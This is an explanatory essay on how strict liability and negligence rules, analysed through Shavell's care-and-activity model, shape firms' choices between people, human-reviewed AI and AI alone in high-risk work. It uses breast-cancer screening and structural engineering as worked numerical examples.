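# Strict liability and the point at which firms let AI replace people in high-risk work

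## Strict liability, negligence and the choice between people and AI

When work goes wrong and someone is hurt, accident law determines who bears the loss. A firm that expects to bear it will count it as a cost of the work, whether it uses people or AI. Firms can now choose between people and AI for some tasks where a mistake can injure or kill, and the rule on who pays for mistakes may affect their choice.

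Breast cancer screening already shows several ways to divide work between people and AI. Screening programmes across Europe have every mammogram read twice, traditionally by two radiologists. Software that assists the radiologist has been on sale since the early 2000s. Older tools mark regions for the doctor to inspect, and newer ones also rate how suspicious each region looks, but the doctor still reads the image. Constantin (2026) reports in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that in September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist looking at them. Vara puts the share of normal mammograms at around 97%, so the potential saving is large.

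The three modes of work are a human alone, an AI whose output a human reviews, and an AI alone. They also apply outside medicine. For example, an engineer can calculate whether a beam will carry its load and sign the calculation, an AI can produce the calculation for the engineer to check and sign, or the AI's calculation can go straight to the builder. In the second case, the engineer is a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews or approves an AI's output before it takes effect.

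A firm can choose between AI and people separately for each type of work. Vara's certificate covers organised population screening and excludes patients with symptoms, and at least one radiologist still reads every scan that the software does not class as clearly normal. A screening clinic could therefore use AI alone for most of its scans and people for the rest. Certification also does not guarantee adoption. According to VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening*, any rollout depends on national guidelines and each country's clinical readiness, so liability is only one influence on a clinic's decision.

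### Who pays for a careful mistake

Liability for accidents, as Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, defines it, is the law on when the victim of an accident can recover losses from the party who caused it. Steven Shavell is an economist at Harvard Law School, and much of the economic analysis of these rules is his. There are two basic rules:

- Under strict liability, the party that causes harm pays for it whether or not it was careful.
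- Under negligence, the party that causes harm pays only if it took less than due care, which is the level of precaution that a court requires.

The sum that a liable party owes the victim is the damages.

Suppose a clinic lets an AI report normal scans alone. The clinic has bought a certified product, tested it on its own past cases and monitored its results, which a court would accept as due care. The AI reports one scan as normal even though a small tumour is visible on it. The patient finds out eighteen months later, when the treatment is harsher and her prospects are worse, and the court puts her loss at €400,000. Under negligence, the clinic pays nothing because it took due care, and the patient bears the loss. Under strict liability, the clinic pays her €400,000 even though it took the same care.

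Courts have made careful parties pay for harm they caused. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case that the House of Lords decided in 1868, water from John Rylands's new reservoir burst through an abandoned mine shaft and ruined Thomas Fletcher's coal mines. The judges held Rylands responsible even though he was not at fault. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) recounts the case and compares two activities on modern American building sites. Courts there generally apply strict liability to blasting but negligence to cranes, which can collapse or drop heavy objects. If a careful builder damages a neighbour's roof, the builder will usually have to pay when the cause is a rock thrown by blasting, but the neighbour will usually have to pay when it is a beam dropped from a crane.

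Under strict liability, a firm pays only for harm it caused, a condition that Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, calls fundamental to liability law. The clinic in the example did not cause the cancer, so it owes the patient only for the harm from being treated late rather than early. That harm may be hard to establish, and the clinic owes her nothing if an earlier diagnosis would not have changed her outcome.

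Negligence also gives courts more to decide than strict liability does. Once causation is clear, a court applying strict liability only has to measure the harm, while a court applying negligence must also decide what due care was and find out what the firm did. Courts can draw on decades of practice to decide what due care means for a crane. If an AI reads scans alone, a court would have to decide how much testing was enough, how closely the clinic should have watched the software afterwards, and perhaps whether a radiologist should have looked at the scan at all.

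Negligence is the dominant rule of the two. Shavell says strict liability applies mainly to certain especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

### Expected liability

A clinic deciding how to read its scans cannot know which of them will end in a lawsuit, so it has to reckon with an average. Expected liability is the probability of a harmful error times the damages the firm would pay for it. If the AI wrongly clears one scan in 10,000, and each such error costs the clinic €400,000, the expected liability is

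1/10,000 × €400,000 = €40 per scan.

Under strict liability, each scan that the AI reads alone costs the clinic an average of €40 in liability, on top of what it pays for the software. Under negligence, the clinic's expected liability is zero if it takes due care and courts recognise that it did. Courts can err about this, so a real clinic might still set money aside. The harm averages €40 a scan under both rules, but under negligence it falls on the patients.

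The probability is usually the harder of the two numbers to obtain. Constantin notes that Vara's headline study tested a different mode from the one that was certified. A clinic pricing the AI-alone mode would need the AI's error rate without radiologists, which a study of an AI working with radiologists does not directly measure.

### Developer, deployer and victim

Shavell's analysis has two kinds of party, "injurers" and "victims". With AI, at least two firms can be injurers. The developer, such as Vara, makes the AI system. The deployer is the firm or professional that uses the system in its work, such as the clinic or the engineering practice. The victim is whoever is harmed, and may be the deployer's customer, such as the patient, or a stranger, such as a pedestrian under a badly calculated balcony.

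The deployer normally chooses the mode of work, so a liability rule can change the mode only if the cost of errors reaches the deployer, either directly through lawsuits or indirectly through the price and contract terms that a liable developer sets. In American health care, the cost usually reaches the deployer directly. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, the head of the Coalition for Health AI, as saying that in most US states the care provider is liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool. Anderson also describes a "standoff" between hospitals and the leading AI laboratories over who will be responsible for AI agents, which act more independently, and says the hospitals he talks to are deeply concerned about using agents in high-risk cases. This is consistent with the idea that liability makes deployers hesitate, though Anderson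 also mentions other worries, including that agents could expose patients' private data.

Doctors would like liability to be shared. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports on a brief in which the American Medical Association gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. According to Tanner, the association's general position is that the party best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm should be accountable.

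### The claim in three steps

If strict liability adds the cost of errors to the price of automation, it may also decide how far automation goes. The claim runs as follows:

1. Strict liability raises the cost of automated errors in high-risk tasks, because the firm pays for the harmful errors its AI makes however careful the firm has been.
2. Adoption of AI therefore jumps at a threshold instead of rising gradually.
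3. The liability rule thus fixes where firms keep humans in the loop.

Gao and Huang (2026) make this claim in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*. They cite Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), which is about accidents in general and not AI, only for the premise that the law governing high-risk work "often" imposes strict liability. The rest is their own reasoning, which they use to score how exposed different occupations are to automation. They argue that a firm extends its use of AI until the gain from a little more of it equals the added expected cost. But the penalty for an error, they say, is far greater when a task carries a risk of litigation than when it carries only a risk of moderate business loss. Adoption therefore settles into "discrete regulatory regimes", and in the riskier ones a human reviewer offsets the remaining liability.

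Once strict liability applies, the first step is little more than the multiplication above. Whether it applies "often" is a legal question, and that word is hard to square with Shavell's description of strict liability as the exception. Even where the rule applies, it doesn't necessarily favour people, because a clinic that is strictly liable for missed tumours pays for those its radiologists miss as well as those the AI misses. If two radiologists and the AI each wrongly cleared one scan in 10,000, strict liability would add €40 to the cost of both modes and give the clinic no reason to prefer either. The rule favours people only when the AI's errors are more frequent or more costly than theirs, or when the law treats the two differently. It favours the AI when the AI makes fewer harmful errors than people do.

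Suppose a radiologist's review of the AI's output costs a clinic €15 a scan and prevents most of the harmful errors. If expected liability without review is €40 a scan, the review saves more than it costs. If the damages were a tenth as large, expected liability would be €4, and a clinic that considered only this cost would drop the review. The adoption threshold is somewhere between these two cases, at the size of harm (or the AI error rate) where the cheapest mode of work changes. A single clinic that compares costs this way would switch abruptly at the threshold, but a whole industry might not, because clinics differ in what they pay radiologists and in how well the AI performs on their patients.

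"Fixes" is a strong word in the third step, because negligence can also keep a reviewer in place. If courts come to regard human review as part of due care, a clinic that drops the review becomes liable for the errors that follow. National screening guidelines could also require a radiologist, whatever the liability rule. Gao and Huang describe the human worker in high-risk tasks as both a reviewer and the "primary liability bearer". Where the firm itself is strictly liable, however, blaming an employee does not reduce what the firm owes the victim, so the reviewer reduces the firm's liability only by stopping errors.

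Shavell's 1980 paper is still the natural place to begin, although its examples are drivers, taxis, restaurants and a surgeon who performs the wrong operation. He compares strict liability and negligence solely by the incentives they give people to reduce accident losses, leaving aside legal costs, attitudes to risk and fairness. His distinction between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do also applies to AI. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care owes nothing, so he has no financial reason to consider pedestrians when deciding whether to make one more trip. A clinic that takes due care is in much the same position when it decides how many more scans to leave to the AI.

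## Shavell's model of care and activity

In Shavell's (1980) terms, the precaution a clinic takes with each scan is its care level, and the number of scans the AI reads is its activity level. Both affect how many patients are harmed, but a court applying negligence usually judges only the care level.

The simplest version of the model leaves out the number of scans. It also assumes that victims cannot protect themselves, which is roughly true of a patient whose scan the AI misreads.

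### How much care to take

Let x be what an injurer spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm an accident does. Spending more makes an accident less likely, though each extra euro helps less than the one before. The cost of care and the expected harm together come to

x + p(x)h.

In Shavell's model, the social goal is to minimize this sum, and x* is the level of care that does so. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) gives an example in which an accident causes harm of 100. The last column below shows what the injurer pays under negligence if the court treats moderate care as due care.

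| Care | Cost of care | Probability of accident | Expected harm | Total cost | Injurer's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 6 |

Moderate care is best, even though it leaves a 10% chance of an accident. Moving from no care to moderate care costs 3 and prevents expected harm of 5, while moving from moderate to high care costs another 3 and prevents only 2.

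Under strict liability the injurer pays for both the care and the harm, so it bears the total cost and chooses moderate care. Under negligence it also chooses moderate care, but it does so because it owes nothing for the harm once it takes that much care.

The argument holds for any numbers, as long as the court sets due care at x*. The injurer will not spend more than x*, because x* already frees it from liability. If it spends less, it must also pay for the harm, so its cost is x + p(x)h. That sum is never less than x* + p(x*)h, which is more than the x* it would pay by taking due care. Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*, first proved that the two rules lead to the same care. Feldman and Frost (1998), in *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort Liability Rules*, describe his article as the first formal economic model of this branch of law.

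Brown's result means that strict liability doesn't by itself make a clinic test its AI software more thoroughly than negligence would. If courts know how much testing is right and can check whether the clinic did it, the clinic will test the same amount under either rule. Any difference must come from how much the clinic uses the AI, or from precautions that courts misjudge or cannot see.

### How much to do

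Now let the injurer also choose z, the number of times it carries out the activity, and let b(z) be the total benefit it gets from doing so. Each time costs x in care and p(x)h in expected harm, so the social goal is to make

b(z) − z(x + p(x)h)

as large as possible. The best level of care is still x*. The injurer should then continue until the benefit of doing the activity once more, written b'(z), has fallen to the full cost of doing it once more:

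b'(z) = x* + p(x*)h.

A strictly liable injurer pays everything on the right-hand side, so it stops at this point. Under negligence, an injurer that takes due care pays only x*. It continues until

b'(z) = x*.

Since each repetition brings less benefit than the last, it stops later, and the activity level is too high.

Shavell extends the earlier example to show the size of the excess. In one of his illustrations, a person walks a dog that may bite a stranger, and care means keeping the dog on a lead. If the owner takes moderate care, each walk costs 3 in care and causes 10 in expected harm.

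| Walks | Total benefit | Cost of care | Expected harm | Benefit less all costs | Owner's net benefit under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 3 | 10 | 27 | 37 |
| 2 | 60 | 6 | 20 | **34** | 54 |
| 3 | 69 | 9 | 30 | 30 | **60** |
| 4 | 71 | 12 | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| 5 | 70 | 15 | 50 | 5 | 55 |

The third walk adds 9 to the owner's benefit. Under strict liability it costs him 13, so he stays at home. Under negligence it costs him 3, so he goes, and society is worse off by 4. A court would not call him careless, since he keeps the dog on its lead every time.

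The two conditions differ by p(x*)h, the expected harm that remains after due care. For a friendly dog, this harm is close to zero, so the rules lead to nearly the same number of walks. For a vicious dog or for blasting, it is large. The case for strict liability for AI on this ground likewise depends on how much harm the AI is expected to do when the firm uses it with due care, which may be small even if the technology is new or alarming.

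Courts could remove the excess by treating too much activity as negligence. They usually don't, according to Shavell, because they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much a firm ought to produce, and then find out how much each actually did. But where an activity is very dangerous and plainly of little use, a court may find someone negligent for doing it even once.

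A court can also limit activity indirectly by raising the standard of care. In the 1980 paper, Shavell shows that under fairly weak assumptions the best due-care standard is stricter than x*, because expensive care makes the activity less attractive. A court following this logic might require more testing of an AI than the safety gains from testing would justify, so that clinics use it less.

Negligence can also produce too little activity. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* points out that due care includes only precautions worth their cost, so a firm may stay small enough that an expensive one isn't required. Suppose a validation study costs €60,000 and would reduce expected harm by €20 a scan. Due care would require the study once the clinic gave the AI more than 3,000 scans, so the clinic might stop at 2,900. This applies to precautions that a firm buys once, which are common with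 software. In Shavell's model, the cost of care recurs with every walk or scan, so the model doesn't capture this effect.

### Strangers and customers

The dog owner sells nothing and has no dealings with the people his dog bites. In that case strict liability is efficient, meaning that it leads to the largest benefit after subtracting the costs of care and accidents. Negligence does less well, and no liability is usually worse still. Shavell ranks the rules the same way for firms that injure strangers, but there the price of the product matters.

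Suppose taxis sometimes hit pedestrians, and competition keeps the fare equal to the cost of a ride. Under strict liability, that cost includes the expected harm to pedestrians, so fares rise and people take fewer rides. Under negligence, careful drivers are not liable, so fares are lower and passengers take some rides that are worth less to them than the full cost, including the expected harm to pedestrians. An engineering firm that uses AI to do the structural calculations for balconies is in the same position if the people below are strangers to the firm.

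When the victims are the firm's own customers, the result depends on what they know. Shavell uses the example of food poisoning at restaurants and considers three possibilities for what customers know.

| What customers know | Strict liability | Negligence | No liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk at each restaurant | Efficient | Efficient | Efficient |
| Only the average risk | Efficient | Efficient | Inefficient |
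| They misjudge the average risk | Efficient | Inefficient | Inefficient |

Diners who know each restaurant's risk treat it as part of the price of a meal, so they avoid dirty kitchens even without liability. If they know only the average risk, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen cannot charge more, because diners can't tell it apart from the others. Without liability, it would have no reason to clean. Negligence makes restaurants take due care, and diners who know the average risk then buy the right number of meals. If diners think restaurant food is safer than it is, they eat out too often under negligence. Under strict liability their mistake doesn't matter, because the price already includes the expected harm and they receive compensation if they fall ill. This holds only for harm that money can make good, so diners who underestimate the risk of dying will still eat out too often.

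Patients seem closest to the bottom row. Few could estimate how often an AI misses a tumour, and fewer could compare one clinic's system with another's. Under negligence, patients who pay for their scans and believe the AI never misses anything will choose the cheaper AI reading, even when a radiologist would be worth the extra cost to them. In a free public programme, patients have no prices to guide their choice, so the liability rule works mainly through the clinic's own budget.

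### When victims can also prevent accidents

Pedestrians can reduce accidents by looking before they cross and by walking less, but they have no financial reason to do either if they expect full compensation for any injury. The law usually addresses this with a defence of contributory negligence, under which a victim who took less than due care bears the loss. Brown showed that strict liability with this defence leads both sides to take the right care, as does negligence.

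Neither rule leads both drivers and pedestrians to choose the right level of activity. Under negligence, drivers who take due care owe nothing for the accidents they cause, so they drive too much. Under strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, pedestrians walk too much because they recover all their losses as long as they take due care.

Shavell illustrates both failures with a numerical example. Suppose accidents can happen only when both injurers and victims take part. Care then costs injurers 3 and victims 2, and the expected harm that remains is 6, so the total cost of having both present is 11. If taking part is worth 35 to injurers and 8 to victims, the victims should stay away, since they would gain 8 but add 11 in costs. Under strict liability they take part anyway, because they pay only the 2 for care. If taking part is instead worth 8 to injurers and 25 to victims,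 the injurers should stay away, but under negligence they take part because they pay only the 3 for care.

Shavell proves that no liability rule can lead both drivers and pedestrians to choose the right amount of activity, as long as the payment depends only on the harm and on how careful each side was. For drivers to drive the right amount, they must pay the whole expected harm of each extra mile. For pedestrians to walk the right amount, they too must bear the whole expected harm, so drivers must pay them nothing. The payment from drivers to pedestrians would therefore have to equal both the full harm and zero, which is impossible. Both activity levels could be corrected if drivers instead paid the state for the harm and pedestrians bore their own losses.

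Both rules are imperfect, so the choice between them depends on whose activity is more important to limit. Shavell uses this to explain why strict liability applies to activities such as keeping wild animals, where the injurer does something distinctive and risky while the victims are only going about their lives. There is little to gain from patients and passers-by limiting their activity, which favours strict liability for AI. But the AI must also be risky enough for its use to be worth limiting, which depends on its error rate.

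A similar problem arises when the victim is the buyer of a durable product. If the maker of a power mower pays for all injuries to careful users, the price of the mower will include the risk, but the buyer will have no reason to mow less often after buying it. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, find much the same for robots that injure third parties. They propose that the manufacturer pay whenever the operator and the victim were both careful. Operators would then use their robots too much, unless the manufacturer charged a fee for each use equal to its expected harm. Such fees are practical for AI, because the software can count its own uses. The proposal covers only robots over which a human operator keeps some control, not fully autonomous ones.

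Brown's result about care can also fail when a precaution is all or nothing. Feldman and Frost consider an accident with expected harm of $100 that the injurer could prevent for $30 and the victim for $25. The victim should prevent it. But if a court compares only the injurer's $30 with the $100, it will find the injurer negligent for not taking the precaution, so the injurer will spend the $30. Feldman and Frost acknowledge that a different reading of negligence would restore the efficient result. Whether to have a radiologist look at a scan is also an all-or-nothing choice, and a clinic and a developer might both be able to catch the same error. A court that looked only at the clinic could make it pay for a check that the developer could do more cheaply.

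### Precautions that a court cannot see

Care usually involves more than one precaution. A driver, for example, chooses both his speed and how often to look in the mirror. A court can often establish how fast he was going, but it will struggle to find out how often he looked. Under negligence, he has a financial reason to take a precaution only if a court can check it. Under strict liability, he pays for any harm he causes, so he has reason to take every precaution that is worth its cost, whether or not anyone could prove it later.

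Shavell (2018), in *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts*, gives the example of texting while driving. Drivers who expected to pay for any accident might generally stop texting. Under a negligence rule they might continue, because they would expect a victim to have trouble proving it. His 1980 paper makes the same argument about research into safer technology, which courts seldom consider when they determine due care.

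This part of the theory may be the most useful for understanding human review of AI. Software can record that a radiologist opened an image and approved the AI's result forty seconds later, but the record doesn't show how carefully she examined the image. If courts accept the record as evidence of due care, a clinic has a reason to collect approvals under negligence, whereas under strict liability it has a reason to find out whether the approvals stop errors and to change the radiologist's workload if they don't.

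A developer's research is another example. According to Guerra and colleagues, courts have no direct way to know how much safer a robot could have been, so they would have difficulty holding a manufacturer negligent for failing to develop a better one.

The argument also applies to victims. Cyclists should look behind them, but a court cannot easily tell whether they did. They have more reason to look under negligence, when they bear their own losses, than under strict liability with a defence that covers only provable carelessness. The choice of rule hardly matters for a patient lying in a scanner, who can do little to prevent an accident.

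Courts can also misjudge precautions they do see. In his 2008 survey, Shavell notes that such errors may lead injurers to take too much care, because a little extra care reduces the risk that a court will wrongly find them negligent. A clinic might keep a radiologist whose review costs more than the harm it prevents, because her signature would help in court. A negligence rule can therefore keep more people at work than strict liability would.

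### What the model leaves out

Shavell assumes that everyone is risk neutral, so a 10% chance of paying $100,000 is as bad for them as a certain payment of $10,000. A small clinic may well prefer the certain payment. Strict liability would then discourage the clinic from using AI by more than the expected harm justifies, unless it could buy insurance at a fair price.

The basic model also leaves out legal costs. Estimates that Shavell cites in 2008 suggest that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. Strict liability probably leads to more claims, but each claim costs more under negligence because the parties argue about due care, so it isn't clear which rule costs less to run. The model also assumes that injurers can pay for all the harm they do. A firm with few assets would ignore any harm beyond what it could pay for.

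These omissions are serious enough that the choice of rule should not rest on the model alone. Shavell wrote in 1980 that his analysis does not explain why negligence is the dominant rule, and he suggested looking for the reason in legal costs and the sharing of risk.

### Is choosing an AI care or activity?

In Shavell's model, the clinic takes care by testing the software, monitoring its results and paying a radiologist to review its output, while the number of scans the software reads is activity. The decision to use an AI instead of a radiologist involves both. The radiologist is a precaution that makes each scan safer, but reading scans by AI alone is also a riskier activity that the clinic could do less of.

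Dari Mattiacci, in *On the Definitions of Care and Activity Level*, argues that this ambiguity affects every precaution. A man cycling home from work can take a long, safe path or a short, dangerous road. Often taking the dangerous road could count as too much of a risky activity or as too little care. Dari Mattiacci resolves the ambiguity by defining the terms according to what courts do. Care is any precaution they include in the negligence test, and activity is any precaution they omit from it.

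Suppose, for example, that a radiologist reads a scan for €20 and the AI does it for €2. The AI causes expected harm of €40 a scan, as in the earlier clinic example, and the radiologist causes €10.

| | Radiologist | AI alone | Clinic chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cost, including harm | €30 | €42 | |
| Clinic's cost under strict liability | €30 | €42 | Radiologist |
| Clinic's cost under negligence, if the choice is activity | €20 | €2 | AI alone |
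| Clinic's cost under negligence, if the choice is care | €20 | €42 | Radiologist |

Under a negligence rule, the clinic keeps the radiologist only if courts treat keeping her as part of due care. If they ask only whether the clinic tested and monitored its AI properly, the clinic replaces her, even though keeping her would cost less once patients' losses are included. So the claim that strict liability determines where people stay involved is strongest when courts treat the choice between her and the AI as a matter of activity rather than care.

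Treating it as care has its own drawback if the standard becomes outdated. Suppose the AI improves until its expected harm is €25 a scan. Its full cost is then €27, which makes it better than the radiologist, and a strictly liable clinic would switch. Under negligence, if a court still insisted on a radiologist, the clinic would pay €20 with her and €27 with the AI, so it would keep her. It would switch, accept that it was negligent and pay for the AI's errors only if the AI's expected harm fell below €18. Shavell observes that an injurer who prefers to be negligent is, in effect, strictly liable.

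Courts could include the choice between a radiologist and an AI in the negligence test. Dari-Mattiacci (2006), in *On the Optimal Scope of Negligence*, argues that the test should include a precaution when doing so prevents enough accidents to justify the cost of examining it. A court can easily establish from a clinic's records whether a radiologist read a scan, much more easily than it can establish how many miles someone drove last year. Malpractice courts also often decide yes-or-no questions, such as whether a doctor should have taken a biopsy. Dari-Mattiacci reports that the legal scholar Stephen Gilles found that American courts already judge some choices economists would call activity, and that the line between care and activity blurs when an activity has a close substitute. A radiologist is a close substitute for an AI that reads scans.

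It is harder for a court to decide whether the clinic should have used one, because it would need to know the error rates of both on that clinic's patients and what each would have cost. Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni (2014), in *Innovative Negligence Rules*, show that when courts cannot verify the cost of adopting a new technology, no finding of negligence can lead firms to the right decision about it, and they may adopt too much or too little. They suggest adjusting the due-care standard to the technology a firm uses, which improves the decision.

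Courts may well treat part of the choice as care and part as activity. For example, they could require a radiologist for patients with symptoms but accept AI alone for routine screening, where the number of scans sent to the AI would still count as activity.

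## How expected liability selects the mode of work

A strictly liable firm can compare the three modes of work by adding each one's expected liability to its running cost. One example is an engineering practice that calculates beams for builders and pays for all the harm its errors cause, whether an engineer or an AI made them. The comparison depends on seven quantities. The values in brackets are illustrative and do not come from any real firm.

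- c_A is the cost of a calculation by the AI ($2).
- r is the cost of an engineer's review of that calculation ($18).
- c_H is the cost of a calculation by an engineer alone ($60).
- p_A is the probability that the AI makes a harmful error (1%).
- p_H is the same probability for the engineer (0.2%).
- d is the catch rate, the share of the AI's harmful errors that the reviewer stops (0.5).
- H is the harm from an error, which varies from job to job.

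| Mode of work | Cost per calculation | With the illustrative values |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | c_A + p_A·H | $2 + 0.01H |
| Reviewed AI | c_A + r + p_A(1 − d)H | $20 + 0.005H |
| Human alone | c_H + p_H·H | $60 + 0.002H |

Using the AI alone is by far the cheapest option to run, but each extra $1,000 of harm adds $10 to its cost, compared with $5 for reviewed AI and $2 for the engineer.

| Harm from an error | AI alone | Reviewed AI | Human alone |
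|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | **$12** | $25 | $62 |
| $5,000 | $52 | **$45** | $70 |
| $10,000 | $102 | **$70** | $80 |
| $20,000 | $202 | $120 | **$100** |

### When review starts to pay

A review costs r and prevents expected harm of p_A·d·H, so it pays for itself once

H > r / (p_A·d) = $18 / (0.01 × 0.5) = $3,600.

The reviewer stops one harmful error in every 200 calculations, and 200 reviews cost $3,600. If a typical error causes less than $3,600 in harm, the practice saves money by skipping the reviews and paying for the harm.

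The same rule appears outside accident law. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, considers software that reads invoices and bank statements, and finds that a human check is worthwhile only if its cost plus the remaining expected loss is less than the expected loss without it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a simpler version in which review removes all the harm. With the beam numbers, a perfect reviewer would be worth paying for from $1,800.

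### When the human takes over

An engineer working alone costs $40 more than reviewed AI and lowers the probability of a harmful error from 0.5% to 0.2%. The engineer therefore becomes the cheapest choice once

H > (c_H − c_A − r) / (p_A(1 − d) − p_H) = $40 / 0.003 ≈ $13,333.

This formula applies only if reviewed AI makes more harmful errors than the engineer. Suppose the AI improves until p_A is 0.1%. Review then becomes worth its cost when the harm from an error reaches $36,000, and reviewed AI makes a harmful error in 0.05% of calculations, against the engineer's 0.2%. The engineer now costs more and errs more often than reviewed AI, so the engineer alone is not the cheapest mode at any level of harm. With these values, the human-alone mode is ruled out once the AI's error rate falls to 0.4%.

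When the harm is very large, running costs hardly matter and the firm chooses the safest mode. Raising damages will lead the firm to bring back the engineer only if the engineer is safer than AI with a human reviewer. Otherwise the firm will bring back a reviewer, as long as the AI still makes some errors and the reviewer catches some of them.

If the harm from an error is fixed at $10,000, AI alone is cheapest while its error rate p_A is below 0.36%, reviewed AI is cheapest between 0.36% and 1.2%, and the engineer is cheapest above that. The practice may not know which range it is in. Lonkar proves that the error rate can be positive even when a test finds no errors. After 300 error-free calculations, the practice could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 1%. It would need about 3,000 to be equally confident that the rate was below 0.1%. At a 1% error rate, review becomes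 cheaper than AI alone once an error does more than $3,600 of harm, while at 0.1% the threshold is $36,000.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies this kind of arithmetic to an experiment with management consultants. On a task chosen because the AI was bad at it, consultants working without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those given GPT-4 (a 2023 model) and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by the 24.5 percentage points of added error gives 47 minutes. If a firm loses the equivalent of more than 47 minutes of work from a wrong answer, it should not use the AI for that task. The figures describe an old model, but a firm can apply the method to any model by measuring only times and error rates.

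Reviewed AI may never be the cheapest mode, whatever the level of liability. Without it, the practice would switch directly from the AI to the engineer at $7,250, where each costs $74.50. Reviewed AI must cost less than $74.50 at that point to be the cheapest mode at any level. It won't if the review itself costs more than $36.25, or if the review costs $18 but catches less than about 25% of the errors.

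The cost limit matters most for work that is hard to check. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that in regulated firms the economic case for AI depends on how much it costs to check an output compared with producing it. A figure extracted from a form is quick to check, so using AI saves money even if a person checks every output. In work that calls for judgement, the checker must redo much of the thinking. If two AIs are equally accurate, the one that makes its sources easy to trace and signals when it is unsure costs less to check.

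A low catch rate can also eliminate the middle mode. Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar conclude from an experiment that, unless people can be taught to avoid certain mistakes when using AI predictions, it is best to assign cases to a human alone or to the AI alone, and only rarely to a human assisted by the AI.

### What moves the thresholds

The next table changes one value at a time and leaves the others as they were.

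| Change | Review starts to pay at | Human takes over at |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3,600 | $13,333 |
| Review costs $9 instead of $18 | $1,800 | $16,333 |
| Reviewer catches 70% instead of 50% | $2,571 | $40,000 |
| AI errs in 0.5% of cases instead of 1% | $7,200 | $80,000 |
| Engineer errs in 0.1% of cases instead of 0.2% | $3,600 | $10,000 |
| Engineer costs $80 instead of $60 | $3,600 | $20,000 |
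| AI costs $1 instead of $2 | $3,600 | $13,667 |

Cheaper AI barely changes which mode firms choose, because the AI already costs so little. Accuracy matters much more. Halving the AI's error rate doubles the potential harm at which firms start reviewing its work, and multiplies by six the potential harm at which they have an engineer do the job alone. Better review leads firms to use reviewed AI on more jobs, replacing unreviewed AI where the potential harm is lower and engineers working alone where it is higher.

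*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) models a firm that chooses a degree of automation instead of one of three modes, and finds effects in the same direction. The best degree of automation falls when failures are more likely or more severe, and when human oversight costs less.

In reality these values are linked. An engineer who spends longer on a review catches more errors, and *Queue & AI* (2026) adds that the extra minutes also delay the other jobs waiting for her. A review therefore costs more when she is busy. The practice might also choose between kinds of review. If a quick look costs $6 and catches a quarter of the errors, it is the cheapest option between $2,400 and $4,800, and the full $18 review is cheapest above that. Strict liability would then affect both whether the engineer checks and how thoroughly.

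The catch rate may also depend on how accurate the reviewer believes the AI is. *Counting the Bandages* describes a test in which AI systems reviewed drafts by other AI systems. The drafts had an error rate of 30%, but a reviewer told the rate was 3% looked things up less and missed more errors. If human reviewers behave the same way, a good reputation for the AI will lower d, and review will be worth less than the practice thinks.

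Reviewers can also introduce errors. Lonkar counts correct outputs that a reviewer needlessly changes separately from errors caught and errors missed. Suppose the engineer turns one correct calculation in 1,000 into a harmful error. Review then becomes worthwhile at about $4,500 instead of $3,600, and having the engineer work alone becomes the better choice at about $10,000 instead of $13,333.

### The same practice under negligence

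If negligence applies and the practice takes every other precaution a court would require, the result depends on how courts treat the mode of work it chooses.

If courts never fault that choice, the practice compares only the running costs of $2, $20 and $60, and it uses AI alone however great the harm. On a job where an error would do $20,000 of harm, the practice saves $58 by using AI alone instead of an engineer, while other people bear expected losses of $200.

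Courts might instead treat any unreviewed use of AI as negligent and the other two modes as careful. AI alone then costs the practice $2 + 0.01H, reviewed AI costs $20, and an engineer costs $60. The practice starts reviewing when H reaches $1,800, half the threshold under strict liability, because review removes all of its liability but prevents only half of the harm. When H is between $1,800 and $3,600, the practice pays for reviews that cost more than the harm they prevent. It never uses an engineer alone, even when H is above $13,333 and an engineer would be the cheapest option counting everyone's losses.

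Under such a rule, the practice has no reason to care how many errors a review stops, as with the radiologist's recorded approvals. A proposal in JOLT Digest, an online publication of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, is intended to close this gap by giving deployers a duty to set up genuine collaboration between people and AI, on the ground that a person's mere presence is not enough.

The $1,800 figure also assumes that a negligent practice pays for the whole harm. If it paid only for the harm a review would have prevented, its liability for skipping the review would be p_A·d·H, and review would again start at $3,600. Shavell uses the whole harm in his 2005 survey, mainly because courts often lack the information to work out what harm due care would have prevented.

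How courts handle doubtful causation could matter even more. According to Shavell, they traditionally hold a defendant liable only if the probability that it caused the loss is above 50%. Unless something about a particular beam shows whether a reviewer would have noticed the mistake, the best estimate of that probability is the catch rate. Taken literally, the traditional test would excuse a practice that skipped a review with a catch rate of 50%, so using AI alone would be cheaper at every level of harm. If the catch rate were 51%, the practice would owe the whole loss each time, and it would start using review at a harm of $1,800. Courts have sometimes made defendants pay in proportion to the probability of causation instead, which would return that threshold to $3,600.

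Courts could also be too strict and treat only the engineer's own calculation as careful. The practice would then choose to be negligent on jobs with harm below $8,000, using AI alone up to $3,600 and reviewed AI from there to $8,000, and would pay for the errors in both cases. Above $8,000 it would use the engineer, although reviewed AI is the better choice up to $13,333.

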